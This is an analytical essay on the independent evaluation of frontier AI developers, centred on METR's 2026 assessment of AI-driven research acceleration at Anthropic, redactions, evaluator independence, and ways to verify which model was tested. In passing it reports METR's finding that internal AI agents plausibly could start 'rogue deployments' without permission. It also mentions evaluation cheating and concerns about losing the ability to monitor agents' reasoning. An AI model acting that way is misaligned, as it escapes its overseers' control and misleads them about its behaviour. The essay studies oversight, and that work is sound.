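An auditor with good test results still needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules the company didn't write. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to use industry best practice and regulations as well as a company's own policies, but they say even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed every step of its framework and still have no agreed way to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently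 minimize" the risk, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

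## A worked case: METR's assessment of AI research speed-up at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to describe the speed-up in Anthropic's own research from using Claude. The speed-up matters because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could suddenly produce extreme and risky capabilities before anyone has safeguards ready. Anthropic has therefore set an early-warning threshold at about a doubling of the pace of progress.

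### Anthropic's judgement

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems. It said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests. The company therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was going.

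In September, Anthropic again concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not met the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out one above two times.

Outsiders could not check either finding, because the evidence was about unreleased models and the daily work of Anthropic's staff. They also had some reason for doubt. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

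### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

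uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists the internal data that the team received. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power that went into each kind of training, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

METR set out its conclusions on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team members had seen the same confidential data but still disagreed, so "about twice" is a majority view.

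### What rose 1.9 times as fast

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates the comparison with a made-up index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so its rate has doubled. At the rate METR estimated, Anthropic would make nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

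The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to analyse the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

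The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside can test. METR included three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models. Thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, and that only the internal models make this argument untenable.

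Even if measured perfectly, the index would cover only some of what matters, because it concentrates on tasks with verifiable results. AI may be improving faster at those tasks than at open-ended work. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. But METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect.

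### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Scores can rise for reasons other than AI, such as a company hiring better researchers, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic was already adding compute before October 2025, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it had not. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

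The 80% matters because METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's threshold use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past. In August, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. On METR's central figures, scores are rising at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, scores would still be rising at 1.18 times the old rate. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, so progress with AI would be about 1.6 times as fast as without it, well short of a doubling.

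The table repeats this calculation for METR's central estimate and both ends of its interval, with different guesses about AI's share.

| Rise in scores compared with the old rate | If AI caused 50% of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These results are probably too low, because they assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If AI had already been making progress 1.3 times as fast, the central case would be 2.0 instead of 1.6, which would meet the threshold. An earlier speed-up of that size is plausible. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, though they were describing their own work rather than a company's progress. Whether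 Anthropic had reached its threshold therefore depends partly on how useful AI was a year earlier, which can't be determined from the rise in scores since then.

The index also measures results, while the threshold concerns the pace of the work behind them. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns. If each further point on the index takes more research than the last, Anthropic must have more than doubled its research effort to double the rise in its scores. Someone who takes the threshold to mean effort could then say Anthropic had passed it even at a figure below two.

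### What Anthropic's staff reported

METR also asked Anthropic staff, who said that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions alone, although there were signs that it would soon do more by itself. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

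Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up can differ from the company's. For example, if half of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast. The gain is even smaller if staff spend the time they save on less important work.

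People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's May survey, participants' median estimate was that their speed had changed by a factor of three, but the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to two, depending on the question. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

Counting output instead of asking people also has problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He wrote this in July, a month before Anthropic reported that it had not reached a factor of two. His calculation assumes that a line of AI-written code does as much as a line people wrote before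 2025. If AI needs more lines for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

All the kinds of evidence suggest a substantial speed-up, but none reliably shows whether it is above or below twofold. This uncertainty matters a good deal if a company has promised to treat a twofold speed-up as a warning, though it matters little for the broad question of whether AI research is accelerating.

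### Whether the warning should have sounded

The second document METR published on 5 November was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's staff had read both the public and a private version of the August report. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the risks become high.

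Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. It wrote publicly that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two wordings and considers the difference between them more important than the speed-up itself. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

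The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. A reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. If the estimate was 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value exceeded 2 would be 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, so it would have put the chance somewhat lower, but still well above zero. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), and that seems right.

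Anthropic also had to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed warning. With Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it chose to risk a false alarm, as OpenAI later did with Astra. In August, when an estimate fell just under the threshold, Anthropic reported that it had not crossed it. It may have had good reasons to treat this threshold differently. A false alarm about research speed would have had its own drawbacks, and a doubling alone would not have triggered Anthropic's promise to delay, which also depends on evidence about its competitors. But readers of the public report could not see that the estimate was close to the threshold, so they could not ask for the reasons.

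By October the case for a warning was stronger. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her conclusion goes further than METR's published review, which concerned the July models.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. METR's transparency policy, part of the approach to risk assessment it published on 14 October, gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

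METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR described the important redactions in a table and in notes in the text, although it found some hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning limits on ideas, data or computing power that might slow progress. METR had found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as it learned more and lacked confidence in its final view. An outside specialist who suspected that METR had missed a bottleneck would have had to argue the point without knowing what METR had examined.

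METR acknowledged that its report was not transparent about the evidence. Much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal for questions this important.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement the same day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought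 Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is a good one. If a rival with weaker safeguards learned from METR's report how to double its pace, the report would have done harm. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the same passages. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so its methods were worth protecting even if they posed no danger. A reader can't tell which reason led to a given redaction, or whether the safety reason alone would have justified it.

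The assessment began before Anthropic gave METR embedded access, under which Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described the assessment and the embedded access as separate arrangements.

### The case for showing the evidence

Cotra (2026) had made the case for openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. She argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own judgements on hard scientific questions.

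She gives three reasons. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy and test them, which is legally and socially difficult for them to do in private. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one by examining how each reached its conclusions. She concedes that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, had an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

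McCandlish's objection applies directly to Cotra's first reason. A company that publishes a better way of monitoring its models wants competitors to copy it, but it fears their copying a better way of speeding up research. The objection is therefore strongest for evidence about how Anthropic achieved its acceleration, and weaker for evidence about how large the acceleration is or why METR's staff disagreed over it. A rival would struggle to train a better model from an account of that disagreement. Anthropic also let METR publish its headline finding, even though it gives rivals some encouragement by indicating that heavy use of AI in research is probably worthwhile.

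Some of the evidence for the size of the speed-up may also reveal the methods behind it. For example, a graph of computing power by type of training could show how much of the speed-up came from AI, but it could also show a competitor where to spend its money. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it could not have disclosed more about the size without revealing the methods.

Evidence too sensitive to show competitors might still be safe to show legislators. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already examining whether Britain should require independent safety tests before companies release their models. In September it wrote to four AI companies that the core issue it had uncovered was trust, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs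 told* reports that at the October hearing, Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told the committee, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe". His assurance did not cover models that Anthropic had not deployed, such as the ones behind METR's figure of 1.9.

Anthropic could let the committee's members read the redacted evidence in confidence. That could meet the duty to explain that Lazar describes while keeping the evidence from competitors. The MPs would then face the same difficulty as METR and Anthropic, whose researchers do not know how to combine the evidence into an overall assessment. The MPs would need advisers who could judge the evidence independently of both organisations.

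### What outsiders can now check

Before November, outsiders had only Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the company's pace. They can now see which index METR used, which periods it compared and how much the result depends on the method. They also know that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public, which they could not have learned from the public report alone. METR had little reason to disclose this if it only wanted to please Anthropic, so the criticism is some evidence of METR's independence.

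Readers still rely on Anthropic for the underlying data. METR tested its method by varying the analysis, but if Anthropic had scored its unreleased models wrongly or left out an unsuccessful one, every version could have contained the same error. Readers now rely on METR to have noticed such problems and to have weighed the hidden evidence sensibly. METR's judgement replaces Anthropic's where the evidence is most ambiguous and the most is redacted.

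McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against its policy. The analysis could explain how Anthropic applies its threshold and what the company would count as crossing it. Even if it agreed with METR's estimate, it would be only weak confirmation, because both would draw on the same data and so lack the independence that Goldman asks of a second opinion.

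If Anthropic releases the models it showed METR, outsiders could run the benchmarks themselves and see whether the scores match. That would be a better check of the 1.9 figure, but it wouldn't test the claim that AI caused most of it. The evidence for that claim is in Anthropic's records and about fifteen interviews.

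## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what that does to their findings

Anyone who accepts METR's figures for Anthropic's speed-up is relying on an evaluator that Anthropic invited in, gave free use of its models and did not have to invite again. People who depend on a company can reach conclusions that favour it without lying, and often without noticing. This does not mean that METR misreported anything.

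### How dependence bends a finding

The choice of evaluator can bias the findings even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use different methods and would put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the company picks the one whose past estimates were low, the public sees only the 1% estimate.

Evaluators have a reason to please whoever pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

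An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company may still hope for future access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the company can supply. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Evaluators and developers may share friends, former colleagues and a view of which dangers matter, so they may overlook the same things. Work by Max Bazerman and others, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A company that controls publication can also change what readers learn without changing the evaluator's opinion.

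Small biases in an evaluator's decisions add up, even when nobody could detect them by examining any single decision. Suppose an assessment involves 11 close decisions, such as how to word a heading or whether to contest a redaction. An unbiased evaluator would decide each one in the company's favour half the time, so the chance that most of them favour the company is 50%. If a wish to stay on good terms raises the chance of favouring the company on each decision to 60%, the chance that most of them do rises to about 75%.

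### The trial in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on this subject comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules:

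- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, or about $900, it covered the average cost of doing the work properly. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover the measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days.
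- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more.

To measure false reporting under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the other half. For airborne dust, auditors there had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% only just within it, but the colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

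The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. Much of the false reporting therefore seems to have come from the old arrangement rather than from unusually dishonest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that estimate comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the strongest reason to cut, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

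The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

### What carries over to AI

The trial shows that an evaluator's findings can depend heavily on who hires it, pays it and checks its work. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and threatened auditors with decertification for inaccurate reports. Those safeguards did little while plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the readings. AI companies that write similar safeguards into their agreements should not expect outsiders to find them sufficient.

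The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to AI evaluation. Many of the auditors there were apparently inventing numbers because their fees did not cover the real work. METR has ample funds and takes no fee from the companies it assesses, so any bias in its work is likely to be much subtler. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries.

Evaluators' findings are also harder to re-check in AI than in pollution testing. Two teams that measure dust at the same chimney should get similar results, which can be compared with a legal limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it counted cheating, so if a second evaluator disagreed with METR, the difference might come from a reasonable choice of method rather than bias.

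Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten. The researchers presume that plants cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that would act on them. Accurate findings about an AI company may have much less effect if nobody can penalize the company.

### Comfort without knowledge

The accounting scholar Michael Power was sceptical of auditing in general. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how methods from financial auditing had spread through British public services such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can seldom inspect the work, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it, and the organisation learns to build systems that are easy to audit. The audit reassures people, though it may not have shown whether patients are getting better. When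 an audit fails, people tend to blame the particular auditor and call for more auditing.

QinetiQ provided the kind of comfort Power describes when it endorsed the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports. An evaluator who confirmed only that OpenAI had held every meeting its framework required would provide the same comfort. Gujarat's old audits fit Power's description less neatly. They were a ritual that continued for years, but they evidently didn't comfort the people who knew them best, since the plant operators, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the results were unreliable.

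Power's critics can reply that imperfect audits still uncover facts. Even after the reform in Gujarat, auditors reported 39% of plants just within the dust limit, while re-checks found only 14% there. But their reports were far more accurate than the old ones, and pollution fell.

METR and Redwood Research likewise learned a good deal from an imperfect inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Perfunctory auditors would probably have missed the gaps. Power's criticism applies more to evaluators who check only procedures than to those who examine raw records and can tell when some are missing.

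### Who funds the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individual donors and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC (2026) reported.

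Donors can influence findings too. Some of METR's donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on catastrophic risks, and an evaluator that kept finding those risks negligible might struggle to raise money from them. That pressure would oppose the pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, but the two might not cancel out.

METR also accepts extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, in which METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent and would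 probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

Gyges is right that METR would struggle to meet an accountant's standard. But few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other, so a strict ban on social ties might exclude most competent evaluators. METR's staff later criticised Anthropic's August risk report, though that does not show they looked equally hard at every topic.

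Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, so the arrangement may meet Anthropic's standard, but the team doing the work may still want Anthropic to renew the contract.

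Developers may also want to buy their evaluators. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but investors and staff at other young companies could reasonably expect that a friendly relationship with a developer might make them rich.

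### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people who described the private talks to Reuters said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

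The companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to compare developers.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators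 disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies mostly fit the sources' account, because Anthropic was describing its "current conversations". One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. According to CNA, Anthropic announced a week later that METR could publish without the company's approval. The change suggests that evaluators had some bargaining power, perhaps because Amodei had already made his promise publicly.

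Under Anthropic's rule for new evaluators, however, an organisation must win the company's confidence before it can publish freely, and until then the company approves its reports. This gives the organisation an incentive to please the company, and it may learn to write reports that the company likes.

A right to redact can also give a company much of the control that a right of approval would. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If most of what the evaluator has seen counts as confidential, the evaluator can publish its conclusions but not the reasons for them. METR came close to this in November, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

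### What METR conceded about its own reports

METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on AI companies affects its work. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It wrote a private report for each company and let the companies decide which non-public information it could disclose. It then wrote a public report that did not need their approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

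METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. METR rarely contested redactions and mentioned them in the report only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies.

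Letting companies withdraw without being named could have misled readers most. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damaging draft and left, the public would have read a report on the other four without knowing that the worst findings were missing. Nothing suggests that this happened, and fewer companies might have taken part without the option to withdraw silently. But METR could have protected readers better by naming every company that started.

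METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful writer would cut such claims anyway. Cutting them would create bias only if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak, and readers can't check whether it did.

The report's conclusion was unflattering to the companies. METR judged that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. METR stood by its findings, so the concessions give readers more reason to question what the report leaves out than to doubt its main claims.

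The same pressure affected the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, but said that, apart from the company's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that their drafting and editing were influenced by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That worry is reasonable, because a harsh report that ended all such invitations could leave the public knowing less. But an evaluator that always reasons this way will be gentlest after serious incidents, when readers most need a frank account.

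### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, a problem that became more visible when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October, OpenAI told AFP that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

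Korbak, who had dealt with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He said talking to METR was his job and he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

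OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it forgave good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, Financial Express reported.

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. But METR was one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed agreements with in November, so the company did not pull back, at least not completely.

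Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees may now tell evaluators less. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving outside evaluators, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the case by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators.

### What each remedy would fix

People have proposed several ways to make evaluators less dependent, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

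| Remedy | What it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The need to please a paying client | The company's choice of evaluator and control of access |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's ability to pick a sympathetic evaluator | Shared outlook and redactions |
| Rotation | Friendships and habits that build up over time | The next evaluator's wish for future work |
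| Re-checks | Careless or slanted work, whatever its cause | Mistakes that both teams make, and evidence neither sees |
| Liability | The temptation to approve work that nobody did | Honest misjudgements |
| Protected staff contact | The company's control over what evaluators hear | Its control over what they publish |

Pooled funding would help most with commercial evaluators such as Accenture. It would do little for METR, whose scarce resource is access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, yet METR still made concessions to preserve its relationships.

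A third party could address the problem of access directly by choosing the evaluator and guaranteeing it a fixed term that the company could not cut short. The evaluator would then not lose its next invitation for writing an unwelcome report. In Gujarat, the researchers could assign audit firms at random because dozens of them did much the same job. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so the third party would have to match each one to the work, and companies would have reason to lobby it. Developers would have to agree to this arrangement or legislators would have to impose it. Some American states have begun to consider related laws.

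The case for rotating evaluators is weaker on its own. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could serve a plant, but a plant could replace one lenient firm with another. In AI, rotation would also waste the knowledge of a company's models and internal records that evaluators take time to build.

The trial gives more support to re-checks, although it can't isolate their effect. If colleges repeat 20% of readings at random, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of ten falsified readings. If someone re-checked whole AI evaluation reports at that rate, an evaluator that writes one report a year would face only a 20% chance of a re-check that year. It would work better for a second team to classify a sample of the transcripts behind every report without seeing the first team's answers. Disagreements between the teams would show readers which conclusions depended on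 judgement. Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy, because nobody can establish the right answer to many questions about AI.

Liability for bad reports does little to deter evaluators unless someone re-checks their work. It could make small non-profits, which could not afford a lawsuit, avoid difficult questions or hedge every conclusion. Large consultancies could bear the risk more easily, but they tend to have more commercial ties to the companies they would assess.

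In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for protected contact with staff, among other conditions, and for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. An employee could then discuss safety privately with an approved evaluator, and the company could not punish her for it, though it could still act against someone who gave secrets to a rival. Apollo could hear from engineers who were not on OpenAI's list.

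Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform support one another. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone re-checks the readings, and an auditor whose fee does not cover the work may skip it no matter who assigns the auditor. AI companies that adopted only the easiest remedy would probably benefit little. A guaranteed term at OpenAI, for instance, would be worth much less to an evaluator if employees were still afraid to talk to the evaluator.

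## What can be verified without trusting the laboratory

Every remedy for evaluators' dependence on AI companies still requires the public to trust the evaluators. For a few narrow questions, outsiders could rely on mathematics or specially built chips instead. One such question is whether the model a company sells is the one that was tested. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest provider can replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. The provider could replace a tested model with an untested one in the same way.

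### Committing to a model

A company can commit to a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, by publishing a fingerprint of the weights file before a test. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the file. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so the company can't later pass off another model as the one it submitted. The calculation takes little computing power, and anyone who has the file can repeat it.

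Outsiders don't have the file, so they need some other way to tell whether the company ran it. They also can't tell from a changed fingerprint how much the model has changed. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and this alters the fingerprint as thoroughly as retraining the model to help attackers would.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, prototype software for proving that a particular model wrote a reply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because the checker learns nothing about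 the weights except that the claim is true.

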